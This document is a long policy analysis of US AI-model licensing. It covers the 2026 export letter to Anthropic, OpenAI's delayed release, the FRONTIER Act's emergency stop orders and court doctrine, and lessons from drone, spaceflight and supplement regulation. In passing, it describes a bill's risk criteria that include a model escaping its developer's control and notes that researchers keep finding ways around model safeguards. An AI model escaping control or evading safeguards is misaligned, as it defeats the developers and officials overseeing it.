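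OpenAI kept its finished model, GPT-5.6, from the public for at least 12 days until officials were satisfied, as it might have under a license law, but no known law or order required it to wait. Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit requires statutory authority and review by courts, so it would not cover the officials' request. A developer would also struggle to challenge such a request, because there may be no formal decision for a judge to set aside.

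The framework is harder to classify because its text is secret. If its terms let officials extend the order's 30-day window or veto a release, and companies feel bound to accept, the framework would in effect be a license. The accord is much less like a license because no release depends on the auditor's findings. That could change if the accord becomes binding, which the White House was considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

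### The dispute over de facto licensing

Many observers concluded in June that the United States now had de facto licensing. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation called the result an involuntary preapproval regime and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew how to satisfy it. The newsletter writer Timothy B. Lee had been waiting to see whether the government was singling out Anthropic or making policy for the whole industry, and the GPT-5.6 delay convinced him it was the latter (*The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did.

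The administration argues that its program is voluntary and that Anthropic brought the export controls on itself. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with its release. Sacks described the letter as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. On this account, the government restricted one dangerous product and lifted the restriction when the developer fixed it, which is closer to a recall than to a licensing system. Reports in mid-June also indicated that the administration had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

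The defense fits the first episode better than the second. No official has publicly accused OpenAI of recklessness over GPT-5.6, which was not yet public, yet the government asked the company to wait. The request was not a license if OpenAI was free to refuse, but a company's freedom to refuse depends on what it expects to happen afterward, and the administration had just shown that it could remove a model from the market within hours. The claim that the program is voluntary would be more convincing if the White House published the terms, including a promise not to punish developers for staying out.

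"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. It slightly understates what happened to Fable 5, because the government formally required a license for that model, though on a doubtful legal basis. It is less certain that the practice has lasted, since the two episodes occurred within a month of each other and the framework that followed is secret. Outsiders cannot check whether developers still wait for approval or only hand over their models for testing.

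Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. The summer's events suggest that courts offer slower and narrower protection than this implies. The Commerce Department could cite a statute, and it withdrew its letter before a judge could rule on it. OpenAI complied with a request instead of challenging it in court.

Several critics of the letter complain that the department improvised, without published standards or a formal test of the model, but they do not object to the government having the power to hold back a model. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute, and Transformer considers some form of licensing probably necessary. An opponent of licensing would instead conclude that a ban has to cover both new permit schemes and powers written for other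 purposes, such as the export controls that section 3(c) left untouched. Legislators have since drafted an exclusive-means clause, which would make one procedure the only lawful way for the government to hold back a model.

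## How Congress could forbid federal licensing

Congress has never passed a general ban on licensing AI models, but an explicit federal licensing scheme would already be unlawful unless Congress had authorized it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may issue a binding rule or order only "as authorized by law". If the Commerce Department announced that every frontier model needed its approval, a developer could sue, and the department would have to name a statute that allowed the requirement.

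A ban passed by Congress would matter most when an agency can cite an existing law as authority to require licenses, usually a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to read new powers into such laws.

### How courts treat claims of new power

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", which the agency read to include shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Supreme Court held that this phrase was too vague to authorize a decision about how the whole country generates electricity. A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, it applied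 the doctrine to the cancellation of about $430 billion in student loans, which the administration had justified by a power to "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency.

A general license for AI models would probably fail this test, because companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the technology, the agency would have to rely on a law older than the industry, and Congress has debated licensing without enacting it. Officials would run less legal risk by issuing narrow orders case by case, since the doctrine offers less protection against them. A letter to one company about two models doesn't look like a decision of vast significance, even though similar letters to half a dozen companies would cover most American frontier models.

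In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also overruled *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulations, including the export regulations that define a "release" of technology. But they are not supposed to defer if the interpretation is new and takes companies by surprise, and the Commerce Department's position in June was open to that objection.

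In February 2026, the Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. The act lets the president control transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, and Trump had used its power to "regulate" imports to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The dissenters argued that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs. No majority has settled whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs statutes, and an administration that restricted a model would almost certainly describe the matter as one of national security.

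### Older laws that officials might stretch

The Export Control Reform Act is the most likely candidate, since the Commerce Department has already used it against Anthropic. It also appeals to officials because Congress exempted decisions under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act's usual provisions on judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second argument to a Hail Mary pass. The rule that an agency needs authority from Congress is therefore hardest to enforce under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute that fits AI models best.

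IEEPA is more promising for restricting models than the tariff ruling might suggest. The act lets the president regulate through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", and the Treasury has long used it to license trade with sanctioned countries. The president could use it to require a license for serving certain foreign customers, subject to the act's protection for informational materials. It is a poor basis for controlling a release to Americans, because the president must identify a threat that comes substantially from abroad and a transaction in which a foreigner has an interest.

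The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies domestically. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. President Biden used its information-gathering powers to impose a notification rule, which made developers report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To use the act for licensing, a president would have to argue that allocating a model to defense includes withholding it from everyone else. A court might accept this for a few weeks while hospitals and banks repaired their software. A permanent permit system would face a direct challenge under the major questions doctrine.

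Some agencies can already require approval for particular uses of AI. The FDA, for example, reviews software sold to diagnose disease, and its authority depends on the software's intended use. It can demand review of a model marketed for reading X-rays, but not of a general chatbot merely because people ask it about their symptoms. Few supporters of a licensing ban want to end FDA review of diagnostic software, so they need wording that preserves it.

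### Four ways to write the ban

The table gives sample wording for each form of ban and its likely effect on the export letter that Anthropic received on 12 June.

| Form | Sample wording | Effect on the June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of construction | "Nothing in this Act shall be construed to authorize a license requirement for AI models." | None, because the department relied on a different act |
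| Flat prohibition | "Notwithstanding any other law, no agency may require approval before a company offers an AI model." | Blocks it, unless the ban exempts export controls |
| Denial of funds | "No funds made available by this Act may be used to impose or enforce a license requirement for AI models." | Blocks it while the funding law lasts |
| Exclusive-means clause | "This section is the only means by which an officer may restrict an AI model because of a catastrophic risk." | Depends on the department's reasons |

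The rule of construction is weak because the words "this Act" limit it to the statute that contains it. Section 3(c) of the June 2026 executive order is limited in the same way. If Congress instead wrote that no provision of federal law shall be construed to authorize licensing, the clause would be almost as strong as a prohibition, because an agency needs statutory authority to act and could not interpret any statute as authorizing licensing.

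A flat prohibition would need exceptions, and officials might stretch any of them. Without exceptions, the sample wording would end FDA review of diagnostic software and might stop aviation regulators from certifying AI in aircraft. A Senate proposal on energy projects has a similar problem. It would prevent agencies from revoking permits or halting construction on fully permitted projects except in a narrow set of "extreme" circumstances, according to E&E News's *Bipartisan Senate duo looks to stop presidential attacks on energy projects*. Officials would call an AI model that can break into hospital networks an extreme case, so they would invoke such an exception exactly when its developer most wanted protection. A prohibition also needs its own right to sue, or the exemption in export law could leave developers unable to enforce it.

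Congress could instead deny an agency the money for licensing while leaving its legal powers in place. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, and officials who do so knowingly can face criminal penalties, so agency lawyers take these funding clauses seriously. But most of the clauses expire with the annual spending law, and a badly worded one can hurt the people it was meant to help. Since 1992 Congress has denied the federal firearms bureau money to consider applications from people seeking to regain the right to own a gun. The underlying ban on ownership stayed in force, and in *United States v. Bean* (2002) the Supreme Court held that applicants could not go to court instead. Similarly, if Congress cut off money for processing AI licenses but kept the license requirement, no company could get a license. To prevent this, the clause has to deny funds for imposing and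 enforcing the requirement.

An exclusive-means clause is likely to attract more votes than a flat prohibition, because legislators who worry about dangerous models can support it and still let the government hold a model back. The government also gives up less, since it loses only its choice of method.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains an exclusive-means clause for AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the same day.

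Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce issue stop orders. A developer needs no permission to train or release a frontier model, which the bill defines as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers development and internal use, the Secretary can act before the model is released. An order can also depend on whether the developer has certain safeguards, so the Secretary could forbid a release until the developer installs a particular filter. For that one model, this would come close to pre-clearance. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs.

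The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct, such as helping to build a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so "imminent" may restrain the Secretary less than it appears to. A court might still require the harm to be near, since otherwise the word would add almost nothing.

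If the bill had been law on 12 June and the Secretary had used it against Anthropic, the Secretary would normally have had to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary could have served a provisional order at once, with a written explanation of the urgency and, soon afterward, a chance to fix the problem. The order would also have had to describe the dangerous conduct, which Anthropic says the letter did not do, and state what would end the restriction.

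Anthropic would have had until 22 June to request a hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it. If Anthropic had applied on the last day, the Secretary would have had until 22 July to decide. The provisional order would have lapsed by 27 July, 45 days after service. An earlier decision could have ended the order sooner, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary rules on the hearing.

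To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order, with full written findings, while the provisional order is still in effect. A final order issued on 22 July would have lapsed on 20 October. The Secretary may renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding. The bill sets no limit on renewals. Final orders and renewals become public, with redactions. Congress receives a copy of every order, including provisional ones, within three days.

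Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed it, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The June restriction lasted 18 days, so under the bill it would have ended before any court could consider whether the evidence justified it. Legion LegalTech went to court after 11 days. The bill would give developers reasons, deadlines and a hearing that they did not have in June, but it would take away the chance to sue early.

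That seems a reasonable exchange if the hearing is fair, but there are reasons to doubt that it would be. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, decides whether the Secretary's own order was justified. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says the bill does too little to set up the office that would carry it out. Developers also cannot easily test an order by disobeying it, since violations cost up to $10 million a day and willful ones can bring ten years in prison.

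Under the bill, the Secretary can't keep a model off the market with a string of provisional orders, because a second order against the same conduct requires materially different facts. However, researchers often find new ways around models' safeguards, and each discovery might count as a materially different fact.

### Subsection (l) and the letter of 12 June

Subsection (l) of section 8 makes these orders the "exclusive means" of taking certain actions against a frontier model. It applies only when officials act, at least in substantial part, on the ground that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It then covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of suspending, restricting, conditioning or otherwise limiting the developer's work on the model or its release. No other law can authorize such an action unless it expressly refers to section 8. If officials use another route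 anyway, their action is unenforceable, and the developer may sue at once for an injunction.

The subsection binds every federal department, agency, officer and employee, "including the President". The explicit mention matters because the Supreme Court has been reluctant to assume that Congress meant to restrict the president without plain words. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act.

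The June letter would meet the first half of the test, assuming that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 exceed the compute threshold. Cutting off foreign customers restricts a model's deployment, and cutting off foreign employees restricts its internal use. Calling the demand an export license would not exempt the department, because the subsection applies according to purpose and effect.

The department's stated grounds are the harder issue. It cited a rule on military-intelligence uses and a statute on emerging technology, and neither depends on a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, likewise describes section 8 as the only way to restrict a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". An order based only on military-intelligence uses would not fit that description.

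Anthropic could answer that the military-intelligence rule was a pretext, because David Sacks and another official had defended the letter by pointing to the danger of hacking. Mixed motives would be enough, since the danger need only be a substantial part of the ground. Courts occasionally reject an official explanation as false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the same department had contrived its reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. But judges are much more cautious about doing so in national security cases. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court accepted the stated security reasons for a travel ban despite the president's earlier remarks about Muslims. An order worded like the June letter would probably survive a challenge under subsection (l), unless officials again defended it publicly by citing a danger such as hacking.

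Even a court that accepted hacking as the real ground would have to ask how much harm the government feared. Officials could say they were worried about espionage or ordinary theft, with harm well below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Oddly, officials who think a model could kill hundreds of people must use section 8, with its findings and deadlines, while those who fear something less serious remain free to use export controls, which give the developer fewer protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes it for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. The exclusive-means clause also gives no protection to models trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

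Drafters could close most of this gap by having subsection (l) cover restrictions based on any danger, large or small, from what a model can do. They would then have to preserve ordinary export controls, for example on sending a model's weights to a foreign army. They could let the Commerce Department keep its licensing power over transfers of weights but require it to use section 8 to cut off access through an API. Under that rule, the government would have needed an emergency order for every customer affected by the June letter. But it could no longer respond quickly to a threat too small for section 8, unless Congress also lowered that section's threshold.

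The clause would have done even less about the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An official request to wait might count as an "action" with the purpose of limiting a release, but the bill's remedy is to make the action unenforceable, and the request already was. OpenAI could have sued the administration, but it had little reason to. Customers who lost time could not have sued, because subsection (l) gives that right only to the developer. A developer that fears losing government contracts also needs protection from retaliation, which the subsection does not mention.

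### The revised bill and its competitors

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later (news release, Targeted News Service). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version still lets the government block dangerous models but no longer displaces stronger state laws. Obernolte, the original Republican sponsor, had not formally joined it by 4 December, though Trahan was still talking to him. Their account does not mention the exclusive-means clause, and the final text may or may not keep it.

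If the revised bill keeps section 8 but drops subsection (l), the Commerce Department would gain the power to issue emergency orders and keep all its existing powers. It could then use either a procedure with hearings or an export letter with ninety minutes' notice. A developer worried about licensing would be worse off than under current law.

An outright ban on federal licensing would go against the main AI bills in Congress. Hashim and colleagues count three serious proposals on frontier AI at the start of December 2026, and all three would let the government block a model. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

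### Later Congresses and the president's own powers

Subsection (l) requires any law that creates another route to licensing to refer to section 8. A later Congress could ignore this requirement, as it could with the 1871 statute on criminal penalties. The most likely threat is a short provision in a large bill that must pass, such as the annual defense authorization. If the provision plainly gave the Pentagon power to approve models before release, a court would have to apply it, even if few members of Congress had noticed the conflict with section 8.

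A president could also claim a constitutional power that Congress cannot take away. The George W. Bush administration made such a claim despite an earlier exclusive-means clause. In 1978 Congress made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and certain criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance inside the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications without the warrants that the act required. When the program became public in 2005, the Justice Department argued that Congress had implicitly permitted it by authorizing military force against al-Qaeda, and that the president had inherent power to order it anyway. Congress responded in 2008 by providing that only an express statute could create a further exception. Subsection (l) also sets an exclusive route and requires express words. That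 would answer an argument that Congress had given implicit permission, but no statute can fully answer a claim of inherent power.

The usual test for such claims comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president who acts against the will of Congress has power "at its lowest ebb" and wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Presidents have occasionally won on those terms, as in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). The Court held that Congress could not make the State Department list Israel as the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem, because the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognize.

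Selling access to an AI model is commerce, which the Constitution places under Congress. It is much more like making steel than recognizing a foreign government, so a president who required permits in defiance of a statutory ban should lose in court. The president's claim would be stronger for a brief order during an actual attack on the country, or if a model had learned classified information. Bush's warrantless surveillance program ran for four years before the public heard of it, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether it was lawful. A license requirement would be harder to hide because officials would have to tell the developer, who could sue the same day.

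## What happened when Congress barred regulators in other industries

Congress has not banned AI licensing, but it has barred regulators from acting in other industries, with bans covering hobbyists' drones, people aboard private spacecraft and dietary supplements. These bans have lasted long enough to show how agencies, judges and later legislators respond.

### Drones and the rule that Congress restored

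For decades the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued only voluntary safety guidelines for people who flew model aircraft. In 2012 Congress wrote that approach into law. Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act provided that the agency "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", meaning an unmanned aircraft flown for recreation within the operator's sight. The ban had no expiry date, but the FAA could still act against anyone who endangered other aircraft.

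Small drones then became popular, and safety incidents increased. In December 2015 the FAA ordered owners, including hobbyists, to register. Owners had to supply a name and addresses, pay $5 and mark the drone with a number. Those who didn't register could face up to three years in prison. About 760,000 hobbyists signed up, according to *That Won't Fly*, by the law firm Kelley Drye. This was a registry rather than a license, because the FAA did not assess hobbyists' fitness to fly, but section 336 covered rules of any kind.

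John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the registration requirement and argued the case himself. The FAA replied that older statutes already required every aircraft to be registered and that it had merely stopped excusing hobbyists. It also cited the 2012 act's general aim of improving aviation safety. In *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, Judge Brett Kavanaugh (2017) rejected both arguments for a unanimous federal appeals court, writing that statutory interpretation "does not get much simpler." He found that the rule imposed new duties and penalties on people who had never had to deal with the FAA, and that a safety goal could not override the statute's text.

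The ruling is encouraging for supporters of a ban on mandatory AI licensing. An agency facing a flat prohibition relied on an older statute, much as the Commerce Department relied on export law in June 2026, and the agency lost. But the ruling came 17 months after the agency's rule, when most of the people the rule covered had presumably long since complied.

Taylor also challenged an FAA circular that barred model aircraft from the airspace around Washington "without specific authorization", which is much closer to a license than the registry was. He lost this half of his case because he didn't know about the circular and missed the 60-day deadline for challenging FAA orders. The court therefore never decided whether section 336 forbade the circular. An AI developer that spent two months negotiating with an agency could lose its claim the same way if the ban came with a similar deadline.

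Kavanaugh had noted that Congress was free to change its mind, and it did so in less than seven months. In December 2017, a clause in the annual defense authorization act provided that the registration rules "shall be restored to effect" at once. Rupprecht Law, the firm of a lawyer who took part in the challenge, quotes the clause, which names Taylor's case but not section 336. Congress repealed section 336 in October 2018, six years after promising hobbyists no new rules. The law that replaced it left them with more rules than before. They must register, pass a safety test and get the FAA's authorization to fly in controlled airspace near airports.

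### Space passengers and the moving deadline

A company needs an FAA license to launch a rocket, but since 2004 Congress has restricted rules that protect the people on board. Before granting a license, the agency examines the danger to the public and to property, as well as national security and foreign policy. It normally has 180 days to decide.

Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, the FAA may write such a rule only against a design feature or operating practice that has already seriously injured or killed someone on a commercial flight, or contributed to an unplanned event that created a high risk of death or serious injury. The FAA must describe the incident when it issues the rule. Otherwise the law relies on informed consent. The company tells passengers in writing about the vehicle's safety record and warns them that the government has not certified it as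 safe, and they agree in writing to fly.

Congress first imposed this moratorium for eight years. It has since moved the end date eight times, once in the same 2012 act that contained section 336. Some extensions lasted only a few months. The latest, in the defense authorization act of December 2024, runs to 1 January 2028. *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), which the Congressional Research Service updated in November, still lists that date.

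Rules would not take effect immediately even if Congress let the moratorium end. The FAA had estimated that, without the latest extension, final rules would take effect around April 2028, more than three years after the moratorium's previous end date of January 2025. If the agency needs the same amount of time after the current moratorium ends, passengers will have no such rules until 2031.

The moratorium does not limit the FAA's authority to protect the public. The agency treats the crew as part of the system that keeps people on the ground safe, so it regulates crew qualifications, medical screening and life support. It has also published recommended practices for protecting passengers, but companies do not have to follow them.

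The FAA has never used the accident exception to write a rule. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed on a test flight, killing one crew member and injuring another. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) describes this as the only event to have met the conditions for a rule. The FAA chose not to write one, and the accident investigators had not recommended one. Because the agency has stayed within the moratorium, no company has needed to bring a case like Taylor's.

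By May 2025 American companies had flown 51 licensed or permitted missions with people aboard, more since 2021 than in the previous 17 years. No passenger or government astronaut had died on one by November 2026. The record is good but too short to prove much. One of the 36 suborbital flights failed catastrophically, and none of the 15 or so orbital flights did. A spacecraft that failed on one flight in ten would still have about a one in five chance of completing 15 flights safely.

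The moratorium also doesn't fully explain the orbital record. NASA buys seats for its own astronauts and requires that a design's estimated risk of losing the crew be no higher than 1 in 270, so companies that wanted NASA's business had to meet a government safety standard despite the ban on FAA rules.

Supporters of the moratorium hoped companies would use the time to agree on voluntary safety standards. In 2023 the FAA found these standards less advanced than expected and said the industry was ready for a new system. In an independent assessment required by Congress, the RAND Corporation did not find that the moratorium had helped standards develop, and recommended letting it expire. The spaceflight companies on the FAA's advisory committee unanimously disagreed. A SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze designs before engineers had found safer ones.

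In April 2025 another industry committee said that slow progress on standards suited an industry with few flights, and saw no urgent need for a new system. That reasonably explains the slow progress, but it is a weak case for another extension because it would justify the moratorium for as long as the industry stayed small. The FAA's advisory committee had said that flights might take decades to become routine enough for regulation. The moratorium's end date has given Congress regular chances to study the question, but Congress has not yet ended the ban.

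### Supplements and the burden of proof

In the decades before 1994, the FDA tried to treat some vitamins and herbal products as drugs or food additives, both of which generally need approval before sale. Manufacturers and some members of Congress resisted. Congress then passed the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, which declared a pending FDA proposal "null and void" as it applied to supplements.

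The act classifies supplements as food and excludes their ingredients from the definition of a food additive, so the approval requirement no longer applies to them. It does not expressly forbid the FDA to license supplements. If an ingredient was not on the American market before 15 October 1994, the seller must usually send the FDA evidence of its safety at least 75 days before selling it, but does not need the agency's approval.

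Even this notification rule has gaps. No authoritative list shows which ingredients were on sale before the cutoff, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (2021). Sellers also don't have to notify the FDA about an ingredient already present in the food supply in a chemically unaltered form. And a company can decide for itself, without telling the agency, that a substance is "generally recognized as safe" in food. The FDA plans to require notice of such decisions, according to NutraIngredients' *US dietary supplement industry 2026 mid year regulatory recap* (2026).

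Once a supplement is on sale, the FDA can act against it if it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk", but the government must prove every element of its case. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can act faster by declaring an imminent hazard, but must make that decision personally and then promptly begin formal proceedings to confirm or withdraw it.

The hardest test of these powers was ephedra, a stimulant that companies sold for weight loss and athletic performance. During the 1990s the FDA received reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths among users. *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, the government's 2007 brief to the Supreme Court by Clement, Keisler and colleagues, recounts the agency's response. In 1997 the FDA proposed warning labels and dose limits, but it withdrew part of the proposal after congressional auditors urged more investigation. In 2004, after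 a seven-year investigation that had collected about 19,000 reports of harm, it banned ephedra supplements, its first ban on any dietary supplement.

A manufacturer sued and won in 2005. The trial judge held that the FDA should not have weighed ephedra's risks against its benefits and had not proved that low doses were dangerous. An appeals court reversed the decision in August 2006, nine years after the FDA first proposed limits. It reasoned that nobody can call a risk "unreasonable" without considering the benefit. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

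The 1994 act itself partly caused the delay, because by ending approval before sale, Congress had removed the main source of the evidence the FDA would later need to stop sales. Manufacturers did not have to run clinical trials before selling ephedra, so the FDA had little good data on low doses. After so many reports of deaths, the agency considered it unethical to run its own trials. It had to rely partly on a scientist's calculation from the effects of a related drug, epinephrine, and the trial judge dismissed that calculation as a hypothetical model.

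After ephedra was removed from the market, companies began selling another stimulant, DMAA, apparently as a substitute, according to *Surveillance of the armed forces as a sentinel system*, an article on detecting harm from supplements. By 2013 the FDA had received more than 100 reports of illness linked to DMAA, including six deaths, and it told manufacturers to stop selling it.

The best national estimate of injuries comes from *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements* (Geller, Shehab and colleagues, 2015), which estimated that supplements caused about 23,000 emergency visits and 2,150 hospital admissions a year. The estimate is based on 3,667 cases found in records from 63 hospital emergency departments between 2004 and 2013. Weight-loss and energy products caused most of the cases involving chest pain or a racing heart.

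These figures don't show how many injuries an approval system would have prevented. About a fifth of the visits involved unsupervised children who had swallowed supplements, and many older patients had choked on pills or struggled to swallow them. Safer packaging or smaller pills might have helped these patients more than a review of ingredients. Relias Media's *Why Dietary Supplements Send Patients to the ED* quotes the researchers as noting that the totals were less than 5% of those previously reported for medicines. Medicines are often much stronger, and their users are often already ill, so this comparison doesn't show that approval is useless.

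In 1994 the supplement industry sold about 4,000 products, worth $4 billion. By 2019 the FDA put annual sales above $40 billion and the number of products at more than 50,000, possibly 80,000 or more. The 1994 act surely made this growth easier, although rising incomes, inflation and online shopping also contributed. The FDA's product count is imprecise because companies do not have to list their products with the agency. In early 2026 Senator Richard Durbin reintroduced a bill that would require them to do so, according to Health Law Advisor's *FDA's Office of Dietary Supplement Programs Signals Key Enforcement and Policy Priorities*.

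Congress has never restored the approval requirement, but it has added milder controls. A 2002 law required manufacturers to register their facilities, a 2006 law required them to report serious injuries, and in 2011 the FDA gained the power to order recalls. *FDA oversight of dietary supplements*, from the Natural Products Association, a trade group, argues that the agency now has ample tools and cites the ephedra ban as proof. The ban shows that the FDA can remove a dangerous product, but the agency needed seven years and thousands of injury reports to do it.

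### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Section 336 was the broadest of these bans and lasted the shortest time. It blocked even a $5 registry, so Congress had to override it to allow that modest safety measure. The spaceflight moratorium left launch licenses in place, and the supplement act left room for notification and injury reports. Both have lasted more than 20 years. This suggests that a ban on AI licensing would last longer if it still allowed the government to collect information.

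Breadth may be only part of the explanation, because the industries also differ in who bears the risk. A drone can hit an airliner whose passengers never agreed to the risk, whereas space passengers sign a consent form and most supplement users choose to take them. A model that helps someone attack a hospital network endangers bystanders, as a drone does. Even a narrow ban on AI licensing might therefore lose support quickly after a serious incident.

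An end date would matter less than it seems. Supporters of the spaceflight moratorium have prolonged it by attaching extensions to larger bills, and AI companies could try the same. But an end date would at least require the ban's supporters to get a new law through Congress to keep it, whereas under section 336 and the supplement act, the people who wanted regulation had to get a new law passed.

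An exception that allows rules only after an accident makes sense if society can bear the first accident and learn from it. The SpaceShipTwo crash killed one person, but a biological weapon that terrorists built using a model might kill thousands before the exception applied. A rule against the feature responsible might also not fit the next model. The spaceflight law partly addresses this by allowing rules after close calls as well as injuries. An AI version could also allow them after dangerous test results, so that officials could act before anyone was hurt.

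The ephedra case shows a risk of replacing licenses with stop orders, as the FRONTIER Act would. An agency needs evidence to justify each order, and the only party able to produce it may be a developer that has not had to test its model or share the results. Speed also matters more for AI. The FDA's ephedra investigation took longer than ChatGPT has been available to the public. When the FDA acted, shops could take the bottles off their shelves, but downloaded model weights cannot be recalled.

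None of these precedents involved a president who claimed that national security required a product to stay off the market. The spaceflight law expressly preserves the FAA's power to protect national security, the interest that the Commerce Department invoked against Anthropic. Taylor could challenge a published rule in court, whereas OpenAI had only an official request when it delayed GPT-5.6.

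## Laws that stop states from licensing models

A ban on federal licensing would still let states require their own permits. Congress can preempt such requirements, and a bar on the states is in one respect firmer than a bar on federal agencies, because state legislatures cannot repeal an act of Congress, while a later Congress can. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to restrict state AI laws since 2025, but none of the attempts had succeeded by December 2026.

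### What Congress may forbid

The Constitution makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid act of Congress overrides conflicting state law, including state constitutions. Congress usually states which laws it means to displace, because otherwise a court has to decide whether the federal and state rules can coexist, and they often can. For example, if Congress required developers only to publish safety reports, a developer could publish its report and also apply for a state license, so a court might well leave the state's licensing requirement in place.

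However, Congress cannot directly order states not to legislate. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 statute that prohibited states from authorizing sports betting. The statute had blocked New Jersey from letting its casinos and racetracks take bets, even though Congress had not made sports betting itself a federal crime. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to a state legislature. A preemption clause is therefore valid only if it rests on one of Congress's own powers and is best read as regulating private conduct.

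Drafters can meet the second condition fairly easily. Under the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, no state may enforce a law about an airline's prices, routes or services. That sounds like an order to the states, but the Court explained in *Murphy* that the act really gives airlines a federal right to set their own prices and routes, subject only to certain federal rules. A bar on AI licensing could work the same way, and it would be safest to state the right directly:

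> A developer may train an AI model, and may release it to the public, without the approval of any state or local government.

Companies sell access to AI models across state lines, so Congress's power over interstate commerce would clearly support this clause. Developers could enforce it without help from the White House. If a state fined a company for releasing a model without a license, the company could cite the federal act in its defense. It could also ask a federal court to stop state officials from enforcing the license rule before they imposed a fine.

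A president alone cannot stop states from licensing models. The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, and an executive order can displace state law only if it draws on a power that the Constitution or a statute provides. The licensing clause in the June 2026 order would not help a developer against a state, because it only explains how to read one section of a federal order.

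### The 2025 moratorium and the December order

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, describes it as broadly restricting state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models. The moratorium would have blocked states from requiring a license at any stage of a model's life.

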